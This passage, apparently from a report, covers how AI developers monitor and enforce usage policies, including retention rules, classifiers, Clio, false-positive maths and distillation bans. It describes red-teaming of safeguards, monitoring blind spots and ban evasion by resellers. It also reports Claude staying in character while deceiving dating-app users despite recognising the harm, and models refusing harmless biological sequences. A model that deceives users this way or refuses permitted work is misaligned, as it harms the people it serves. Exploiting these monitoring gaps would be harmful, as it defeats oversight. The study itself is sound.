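Fiction raises the same difficulty. Anthropic forbids impersonating real people to mislead an audience, but allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. A satirist might ask for a resignation speech by a real minister, and so might someone who plans to pass it off as genuine. Whether the speech is clearly disclosed as satire depends on how it is presented on the page where it eventually appears.

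A developer can make violations visible in outputs, and a clause easier to enforce, by removing the clause's exceptions, but the clause then forbids more harmless work. Anthropic's ban on sex scenes has no exception for novels, so a reviewer can identify a violation from the output alone, but romance writers lose a legitimate use. OpenAI accepted the same tradeoff when it banned all adult content in 2021.

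### What the developer keeps and can read

The amount of this evidence depends on how the customer accesses the model. The table's information on consumer apps is from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's help pages. The cloud row is based on documentation from AWS and Microsoft, whose Azure cloud hosts OpenAI's models.

| Access | What the developer keeps | What it can read |
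|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Chats until the user deletes them, then for up to 30 days; at Anthropic, flagged chats for up to 2 years and their classifier scores for up to 7 | Whole conversations, including old ones |
| API | Prompts and outputs, usually for up to 30 days; at Anthropic, longer if flagged | Recent requests and answers, but not what the operator does with them |
| Zero data retention | At Anthropic, classifier results and flagged content; at OpenAI, images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Automated systems can check each request as it passes; afterwards, only the exceptions remain |
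| Cloud provider (Bedrock, or OpenAI's models on Azure) | No prompts or outputs; the cloud provider keeps any log | No prompts or outputs |
| Downloaded model | Nothing | Nothing |

Anthropic may keep less of its API traffic than the table indicates. The 30-day figure comes from its privacy pages, but according to its newer developer documentation, Anthropic keeps no prompts or outputs by default, except for its most capable models or when a feature needs storage. In consumer apps, a chat disappears from view as soon as the user deletes it, but a copy may remain for a while. OpenAI may keep even temporary ChatGPT conversations, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

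Zero data retention mainly hides patterns across requests, because a classifier has no earlier requests to compare a new one with. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results for customers with this arrangement. These could show that one account keeps triggering the same warning, but they don't help when each request looked innocent on its own.

For this reason, in June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2, even for business customers who had zero data retention. No employee can read those conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in particular circumstances, such as when an automated system flags one. The reviewers cannot alter the record of who opened which conversation. A violation that no classifier flags can therefore stay in the log for a month, visible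 in principle but unread, until Anthropic deletes it.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use models on these terms. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the log in their own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the warnings go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. While it built the system, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on two of the affected models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On Bedrock, AWS extends this until 31 December 2026.

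Customers who receive warnings can supply facts that the log lacks. For example, a bank's security team knows whether it ordered last night's attack on the bank's own servers, and can quickly clear the tester. But if the bank's management is behind the violation, the warning goes to the people responsible for it. Warning the customer therefore works better against thieves and rogue employees than against a company that has decided to save money by cutting human review.

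OpenAI has built a similar system, Private Safety Processing, for customers with zero data retention. Automated systems compare related requests, but OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. They can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, who may then choose to share the underlying conversations. Innocent customers have good reason to share them, unlike guilty ones, but an innocent law firm may still refuse in order to protect its clients.

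OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention on particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It must notify the customer in writing first, so a violator can stop before its content is kept.

On a cloud provider's platform, the provider may see patterns that the model's developer cannot. Microsoft looks for recurring signs of abuse in Azure traffic and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models review the sample by default, and Microsoft employees also review it where necessary. Some customers get approval to switch off data storage and human review, which leaves only automated checks. In either case, OpenAI receives none of the prompts or outputs. An older version of AWS's guide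 to abuse detection allowed AWS to share anonymised classifier figures with model developers. From those figures, a developer could learn how often its rules were being broken, but not who was breaking them.

A developer receives no logs from a downloaded model, even if the licence restricts its use, and may receive none from a model on a classified network. The developer would have to learn of a violation from its effects, such as a published image or a fraud victim's report, and then work out which model was used.

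### Why agents leave more evidence

Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own work and use of tools in a repeated cycle of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. When a chatbot ranks the gym's applicants, the rejections go out later, through software that the developer can't see. If the gym instead tells an agent to rank the applicants and reject the bottom 180, the agent writes a command to the email program for each rejection. The gym's software carries out the command and returns the result to the agent so that it can continue. Both the command and the result pass through the developer's servers.

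The log now contains 180 commands to send rejections, issued seconds after the ranking, with no message from a person in between. The hotel's log contains only the ranking, so the developer can now tell the two employers apart. When the model uses tools, the developer's records therefore show part of a violation that would otherwise happen only on the customer's premises.

The evidence still isn't proof, because the gym's software might hold each email until a recruiter clicks "approve" and tell the agent only that it has gone out. The log would then look the same as one from an employer with no such check. Anthropic's research on agents has a similar uncertainty. According to a summary by Darwin AI, a software vendor, 73% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's API *appeared* to have a human involved in some way. That is also a much lower standard than meaningful review by a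 qualified person. Only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but emailing a rejection to an applicant would be among them.

How much the developer sees also depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic says its code execution tool runs programs in containers, and that it keeps the container data for up to 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention. Its tools for typing commands and operating a computer run on the customer's side, and the customer stores the files and screenshots. Anthropic receives what the software sends back to the model, and the customer's retention terms determine whether Anthropic keeps it. If the gym's agent starts a script called "nightly update", the log may show only the script's name and a message that it finished, even though it sent all 180 rejections.

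## How developers search for violations, and how often they err

Developers check their logs in stages. Programs first score every message in real time, and in the last stage staff investigate a few cases in depth. The later stages use evidence that the earlier ones lack, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history or facts from outside the log. They also cost more per case, so developers apply them to far fewer cases.

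### From a live request to an outside tip

A real-time classifier scores a request, or an answer as the model writes it, so that the developer can stop the answer before it does harm. Some are language models that process the text of the conversation. Others, called probes, are far smaller programs that compute a score from the main model's activations, the internal numbers it already produces as it processes each word. Anthropic blocks a few answers outright based on these scores. In other cases it adds instructions to steer the model, for example when a user seems to want spam or malware. On its own products, it also computes hashes (short codes that identify a file) for uploaded images and compares them with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

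Real-time classifiers have to judge a conversation before it is over. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that their company, Reflection AI, built to detect help with cyberattacks. The probe missed 168 of 2,828 harmful sessions entirely. In another 795, its first alert came in a later passage than the first harmful one, by which time an agent might already have wiped a database.

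A scan of stored conversations can cover the whole exchange and use knowledge the developer gained afterwards. If investigators learn in June how a group of fraudsters words its requests, they can search May's log for the same wording. A scan can also start from the users instead of the text. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a sweep of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. The sweep found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the results could also serve harmful ends.

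A user whose messages each score just below the threshold may escape both kinds of check. Adding up the scores for each account can reveal such a user, and Anthropic investigates patterns of violations before it decides whether to act against an account. However, raw totals are misleading because busy accounts get more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, an innocent firm that sends 50,000 messages will get about 50 flags.

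Account totals also rely on each account belonging to one customer. Anthropic found an account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of these customers had Claude draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Any total for the account would have mixed that customer's requests with the others'.

Anthropic traced the relay's logins to intermediary servers that a group of banned accounts had also used. Links like this expose operations that look unremarkable one account at a time. They are especially useful against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500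 accounts, or about 850 per account, a volume that an ordinary software firm might also need. Anthropic looks for irregularities in metadata, the data about accounts and connections, and tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them. It has also built classifiers specifically to detect attempts to extract a model's abilities.

Software can connect accounts, but people usually have to interpret the connection. Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team for sophisticated cases. According to the company's September report, its biological classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. The team investigated further because the application described civilian researchers who would do the work at a military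 research institute. The team found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions, and Anthropic banned all the associated accounts.

Investigations also improve the automated stages. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts after its automated safeguards and investigators found cyber misuse. It analysed what these users had done, then extended its probes to the riskiest kinds of behaviour.

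Other companies can supply evidence that the developer's own logs don't contain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams and covert influence operations whose operators combined AI with websites and social media accounts. These operators may also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that resumed after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI had the prompts, but any videos made from them would have been in the other companies' records.

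In a case from Anthropic's September report, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. Another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. Anthropic passed the details to the other providers. A company whose model only edits portraits is unlikely to discover a dating fraud without such a tip.

Threat reports show that each of these routes can work, but they are poor evidence of how often each one does, because they contain only cases that a developer found. Anthropic also says it selected its most notable and novel cases.

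### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

A classifier looks for violations that somebody thought to define. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced a tool that sorts conversations first and leaves people to look for trouble in the results. As Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) explains, the tool, named Clio, works in four steps, all carried out by Claude:

1. It extracts attributes of each conversation, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns.
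2. It groups similar conversations.
3. It gives each group a title and a summary that leave out private details.
4. It arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Analysts see only groups with enough users or conversations to hide any individual. If a group's title describes something forbidden, such as misleading fundraising emails for a campaign, authorised staff on the enforcement team can identify the accounts behind it and review them.

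In September 2024 Anthropic found through Clio a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that checked each one separately would have correctly passed them all. Anthropic removed the network because of the pattern across its accounts.

Anthropic also compared Clio with its existing classifiers. Both systems rated how concerning groups of conversations were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This doesn't measure accuracy, since both systems could make the same mistake. The disagreements revealed mistakes by the classifiers, which had missed some forbidden content when users asked for a translation. They had also flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons.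 Clio made mistakes too, and at the time Anthropic did not use its results for automatic enforcement.

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The company has also let outside researchers use it, in a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. When the categories reveal violations, Anthropic's enforcement staff receive the aggregated data.

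A badly worded question can put conversations into the wrong category, and the error is hard to catch because the privacy protection prevents anyone from opening the conversations to check. The outside groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

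Most of the published results contain little about operators. The original paper, *Clio* (2024), excluded business customers, including everyone on the API, and Anthropic did the same in the pilot. Neither would have covered an employer that ranks job applicants through the API. For such customers, the nearest equivalents are Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which compare related requests automatically. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth closer study, but OpenAI uses it to evaluate how safely its models behave.

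### Why most alerts about rare violations are false

Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who break a particular rule. A classifier with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 other accounts. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts then belong to violators, and closing them all would shut out about 111 innocent customers for each violator.

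If *p* is the share of accounts that break the rule, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is only 0.00001, so precision depends mostly on how often innocent accounts are flagged. Perfect recall would raise precision from 0.89% to just 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would raise it to about 8%.

Developers can also add a second review. Suppose it confirms 95% of the violators sent to it and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent accounts as violators.

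| Stage | Violators remaining | Innocent accounts remaining | Share who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Precision has risen about fiftyfold, but four or five more violators are missed. Slightly more than half of the remaining accounts are innocent, so the result is a weak basis for closing them without further inquiry. At ten minutes per account, reviewing 10,090 accounts would also take one person 42 forty-hour weeks.

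The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so the review wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent accounts that the classifier has wrongly flagged. But these accounts are not typical. Many might belong to security testers whose authorised work looks like an attack, and a reviewer who has only the same log may well make the same mistake. If the review wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alerts, 2,000 innocent accounts would remain and precision would be about 4%.

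Stages that use different evidence are more likely to make different errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that several of Anthropic's classifiers gave to attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This supports mixing designs, but the comparison used hostile requests, so it doesn't show whether a probe and a text classifier would flag the same innocent users. Asking the customer for a tester's letter of authorisation adds evidence that neither classifier has.

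### Results on test sets and on real traffic

A developer can measure recall directly on a test set because someone has labelled which conversations are harmful. Real traffic has no such labels, so the developer can easily count only the conversations it flags.

Cunningham and colleagues report one of the lowest flag rates for a system at full scale. The system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. This needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a text classifier that checks every exchange. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025, without changing the model's answers, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

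Anthropic's first system was much more intrusive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that it would have refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The new design's saving in computing power is much clearer than its effect on refusals. It seems to account for little of the fall in refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic.

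The 0.05% includes both correct and false flags, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher than that, but the precision (the share of flags that are correct) is unknown. Out of 10 million requests, the system would flag 5,000. If 100 of the 10 million were real violations and the system caught them all, 98% of its flags would be wrong.

To estimate what the system misses, Anthropic paid people to attack it. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. No single method got detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't measure the share of violations the system catches in ordinary traffic, where violations may look nothing like these attacks.

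Cyberattacks are harder to separate from permitted work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that harmful requests closely resemble common defensive ones and somewhat resemble ordinary programming, which is even more common. They built a probe that classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. On their test sets, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on long ones, and training on varied data only partly solved this. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

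Alfano and colleagues published separate results for conversations from different sources. They chose two thresholds for the probe so that it would flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set separate from the final test. The coding sessions in the last row come from real users and are all harmless.

| Source of sessions | Harmful sessions detected (1% setting) | Harmless sessions flagged (1% setting) | Harmful sessions detected (5% setting) | Harmless sessions flagged (5% setting) |
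|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by an automated attacker | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Recorded in deployment | 72.7% | 1.32% | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Ordinary coding | None to detect | 0.09% | None to detect | 0.56% |

At the stricter setting, the probe missed about 8% of the harmful sessions that an automated attacker had generated, but 27% of those recorded in deployment. It also wrongly flagged harmless deployment sessions about six times as often as harmless generated ones. A developer that tested only on generated attacks would badly overestimate its system's accuracy. The probe takes little computing power to run. It reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it had its own graphics processor, and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model, with 64 people using the system at once.

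Even the deployment figures may overstate the probe's accuracy. A language model labelled the conversations by working through a series of questions about the policy. When its answers left the outcome uncertain, the passage received no label and was left out of the results. This excluded many borderline passages, on which people would probably disagree too. Other labelling errors made the probe look less accurate than it was. When the researchers inspected passages labelled harmless that the probe had flagged within harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful.

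The share of sessions that are harmful matters even more. Of the 6,282 test sessions, 45% were harmful. At the stricter setting, the probe detected 80.2% of them and flagged 0.98% of the harmless ones, so more than 98% of its alerts were correct. If only one session in 10,000 were harmful, the same rates would mean that 0.8% of alerts were correct. With the lower false positive rate from ordinary coding, about 8% would be correct.

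Published rates also depend on how testers count undecided cases. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will process. In a single run, recall was 94.77% or 0.80%, and the false positive rate was 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how one counts the cases that the system referred to a person. It referred 68.5% of all traffic, far more than most developers could review.

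Refusals create a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) had Claude models screen biological sequences for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% and 37.6%, while Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. Counting refusals as detections, instead of excluding them, changed measured recall about tenfold. But a model that refuses more than a third of harmless sequences may be reacting to the subject as a whole, so its refusals are weak evidence that it recognised a toxin.

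Developers discover some false positives only when a customer complains. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, but that number excludes people who were wrongly banned and never appealed.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Rules with narrow definitions are easier to enforce automatically. Matching images against a database of known child abuse material is the closest to a mechanical check, because the database defines what counts as a violation. No user has a legitimate reason to upload such an image to a chatbot, so context hardly matters. But matching can't identify new images. A classifier has to judge those from their content, and its error rate is separate from that of matching.

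Anthropic's biological classifier also has a narrow target. It looks for information that would help novices make known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic describes two researchers whose work fell outside that definition and largely passed the classifier, as Anthropic intended. One built a collection of venom toxins and a program for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Both projects could have helped someone make a poison.

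Anthropic closed the accounts because the researchers were using Claude from regions it doesn't serve, which is far easier to establish than a scientist's intentions. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. A biological classifier may therefore score well partly because its definition leaves out difficult cases.

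Most cases of deception are difficult. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters on the Chinese studio's dating apps and talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed the characters were human. The operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

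A text classifier strict enough to catch these conversations would probably also flag many honest companion apps, whose users know they are talking to software. The accounts themselves gave Anthropic more evidence. Most were connected to reseller networks, which the company often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse.

Unlicensed advice may be harder still to detect, because so much permitted use resembles it. The Stanford group in the Anthropic pilot found that over half of the conversations it studied involved people giving Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. This was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. A classifier can detect legal advice about someone's lease, but not whether a lawyer was appropriately involved, as OpenAI's rule requires. None of the measurements above covers this rule or the dating-app kind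 of deception. To measure either, a developer would first need reliably labelled conversations, and labelling many of them would require asking the operator whether a lawyer was involved.

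## How developers identify and sanction violators

A developer can use its logs to trace a request to an account, but the account may not belong to the person who broke the rule. If someone asks a bookkeeping firm's AI assistant for ransomware, the request reaches the developer under the firm's account. The person who typed it may be a customer of the firm, an employee, or a thief who has stolen the firm's API key, the secret code its software uses to access the model. The firm is responsible under its contract in all three cases. The developer therefore has to establish separately which account was used, who controls it and who is responsible.

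### Who is behind an account

Three common situations make it harder to act against the right person:

| Situation | What the developer sees | Who may be behind it | Who is responsible under the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people use one API key | One account with mixed traffic | Any of them, or a thief | The account holder |
| A reseller relays its customers' requests | The reseller's accounts | Customers unknown to the developer | The reseller; its customers may never have seen the developer's terms |
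| A banned user opens another account | An account with no history | The banned user | The banned user, and anyone who lent them an account |

Closing an account does little to stop a violator who has several, and it cuts off innocent users if the account is shared. Both problems arise with a reseller who has thousands of accounts and thousands of customers. Anthropic forbids customers to evade a ban through a new or borrowed account, to give a banned person access, or to resell access without permission. These clauses give it grounds to close such accounts once it has identified them.

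OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) hold individuals responsible in much the same way as operators. Someone who publishes a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, must ensure that it complies with the usage policies, and someone who lets an AI agent act for them is responsible for what it does. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to prove who typed a request or what they intended, and the account holder has a reason to find the culprit. In ChatGPT's business versions, an administrator may be able to suspend a single employee so that everyone else keeps their access, provided OpenAI gives the operator the chance to do so.

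### Distillation campaigns

Violators can be hard to identify and punish, as in cases of distillation. Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train any AI model without its permission. OpenAI's ban covers only models intended as alternatives to its own, but it includes many kinds of help with training them. For example, customers may not use an OpenAI model to write training tasks, score a rival model's answers or filter its training data, even if somebody else does the training. Within these limits, they may still use OpenAI's models for research and to evaluate other models.

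In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how Anthropic connected the accounts. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and it became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

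These links show that accounts belong together but not who runs them. For that, Anthropic used other evidence:

| Lab | Exchanges | Evidence that it controlled the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

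In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but outsiders still have to take the attributions largely on trust because most of the evidence is in Anthropic's private records.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The company says it has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It also shares technical evidence with other labs, cloud providers and authorities.

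Another campaign began two months after the February announcement. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. They generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, far more than the three earlier labs combined. The bans and publicity had not ended the practice. They may have made it more expensive, since resellers have to replace their accounts, but the figures aren't enough to tell how much distillation there would have been without these measures. Better detection could also explain part of the increase.

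A banned violator also keeps the answers already collected, and even a small collection can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small collection made by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's models. A single account could collect 5,000 answers without attracting much attention, so systems that look for huge volumes will miss some useful distillation.

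### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' claim that the companies sent requests through fake accounts, cloud providers, unofficial resellers and services that strip out identifying data, and that their systems automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also accused the companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of programmers.

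The agencies wrote that all this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that Beijing directed it. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the United States should refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

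The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate and notes that leading labs distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But this doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts, because a company can use a legitimate technique on material it got by breaking a contract. Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

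Even after identifying a company, a developer can do little beyond closing its accounts. Anthropic has asked the US government for help, but Osmonbekov (2026) points out that export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at the time. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

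### Checking customers in advance

A developer can also find out who controls an account before granting access to risky abilities. It then doesn't have to refuse everyone a use that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals three levels of access:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
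|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies or digital IDs, and a contractor called Persona holds the images. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

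An established testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team access with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A company that tests its own systems has to document its security programme and team. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized access.

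These checks establish an applicant's identity and experience, but Anthropic relies partly on promises about later conduct. Applicants declare that they have certain security controls, such as background checks on staff, and in-house teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic therefore usually requires participants to let it retain their data, and it can withdraw access if it sees a violation. Some organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally with zero data retention, which leaves Anthropic less evidence to check.

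Approval under Anthropic's programme covers only independent research and work on the applicant's own systems. Each product or service for customers needs a separate application, and even then customers can't prompt the model directly or see its raw output. For example, a security firm may use Claude to test a bank and deliver a report that its own staff have reviewed, but it can't give the bank a chatbot with the looser safeguards. These limits keep unverified end users away from the model. Anthropic may remove firms that serve customers without approval.

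Anthropic runs a similar programme for the life sciences. OpenAI checks the identity, employer and authority to apply of anyone seeking its trusted access for biology research. The research also has to fit the institution's mission, so a cancer institute would need a good explanation for a project on making a virus spread more easily. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls.

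An exception to OpenAI's usage policy covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A new OpenAI rule requires approval for services that let third parties access its models directly, such as those that relay customers' requests to OpenAI. A bookkeeping firm doesn't need this approval merely because its product contains a model. The rule lets OpenAI question intermediaries before customers it doesn't know gain access. The policy doesn't specify what OpenAI checks in these reviews, or require intermediaries to identify their customers.

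Verification excludes or delays some honest users. An independent researcher can't get Red Team access from Anthropic, however skilled they are, and a new firm may have to wait a year. Criminals can also try to abuse the programmes, as they did with Anthropic's earlier arrangements for security researchers. Verification doesn't address violations that need no special access, such as spam. It works best where permitted users are few and have a checkable record, as in professional security testing.

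### From a warning to a ban

Under its policy, Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation by warning the user or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating their access. OpenAI's policy mentions loss of access and unspecified "other penalties". OpenAI can also remove a custom GPT without notice, and this doesn't necessarily close its maker's account. Both companies can take away special access and leave ordinary access in place. A developer may also sue or contact the authorities.

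Developers can also give suspected violators worse answers. In June 2026 Anthropic faced a backlash for silently downgrading some requests to Fable 5. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company then agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. Three months later, the American agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against distillers, who would switch accounts if they knew and might otherwise train a model on bad data. But The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way to know. Such a customer could hardly appeal, and might rely on a faulty answer.

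Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months. The table combines the updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Bans overturned on appeal | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 1,500 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 1,700 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 42,000 | 3.7 |

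In the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes, or become more willing to correct them. The share of bans overturned is low in every period, but this doesn't show that nearly all the bans were right. In the second half of 2025 Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and received only 52,000 appeals, about 3% of which succeeded. Someone running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may move to another company's chatbot instead.

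The totals are also a poor measure of how many people broke the usage policy. Anthropic bans accounts for other reasons too, including use from regions it doesn't serve, and a network of 25,000 accounts adds 25,000 to the total even if one company runs it.

Developers have also cut off operators. In January 2024 OpenAI closed the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because OpenAI prohibited political campaigning and impersonation without consent. In November 2025 it suspended the toymaker FoloToy, which had failed to control what its AI teddy bear might tell a child; the bear had talked to testers about sex and told them where to find knives.

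Cutting off an operator is the surest way to stop misuse of its product, and the threat gives other operators a reason to supervise their users. But a cutoff is a crude response to misuse by one end user. If the bookkeeping firm has 5,000 customers and one of them asks for ransomware, closing the firm's account takes the assistant away from the other 4,999. It makes more sense to have the firm suspend that customer, and to close the firm's account only if it refuses or keeps admitting customers who misuse the assistant.

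### Bans that reach too far

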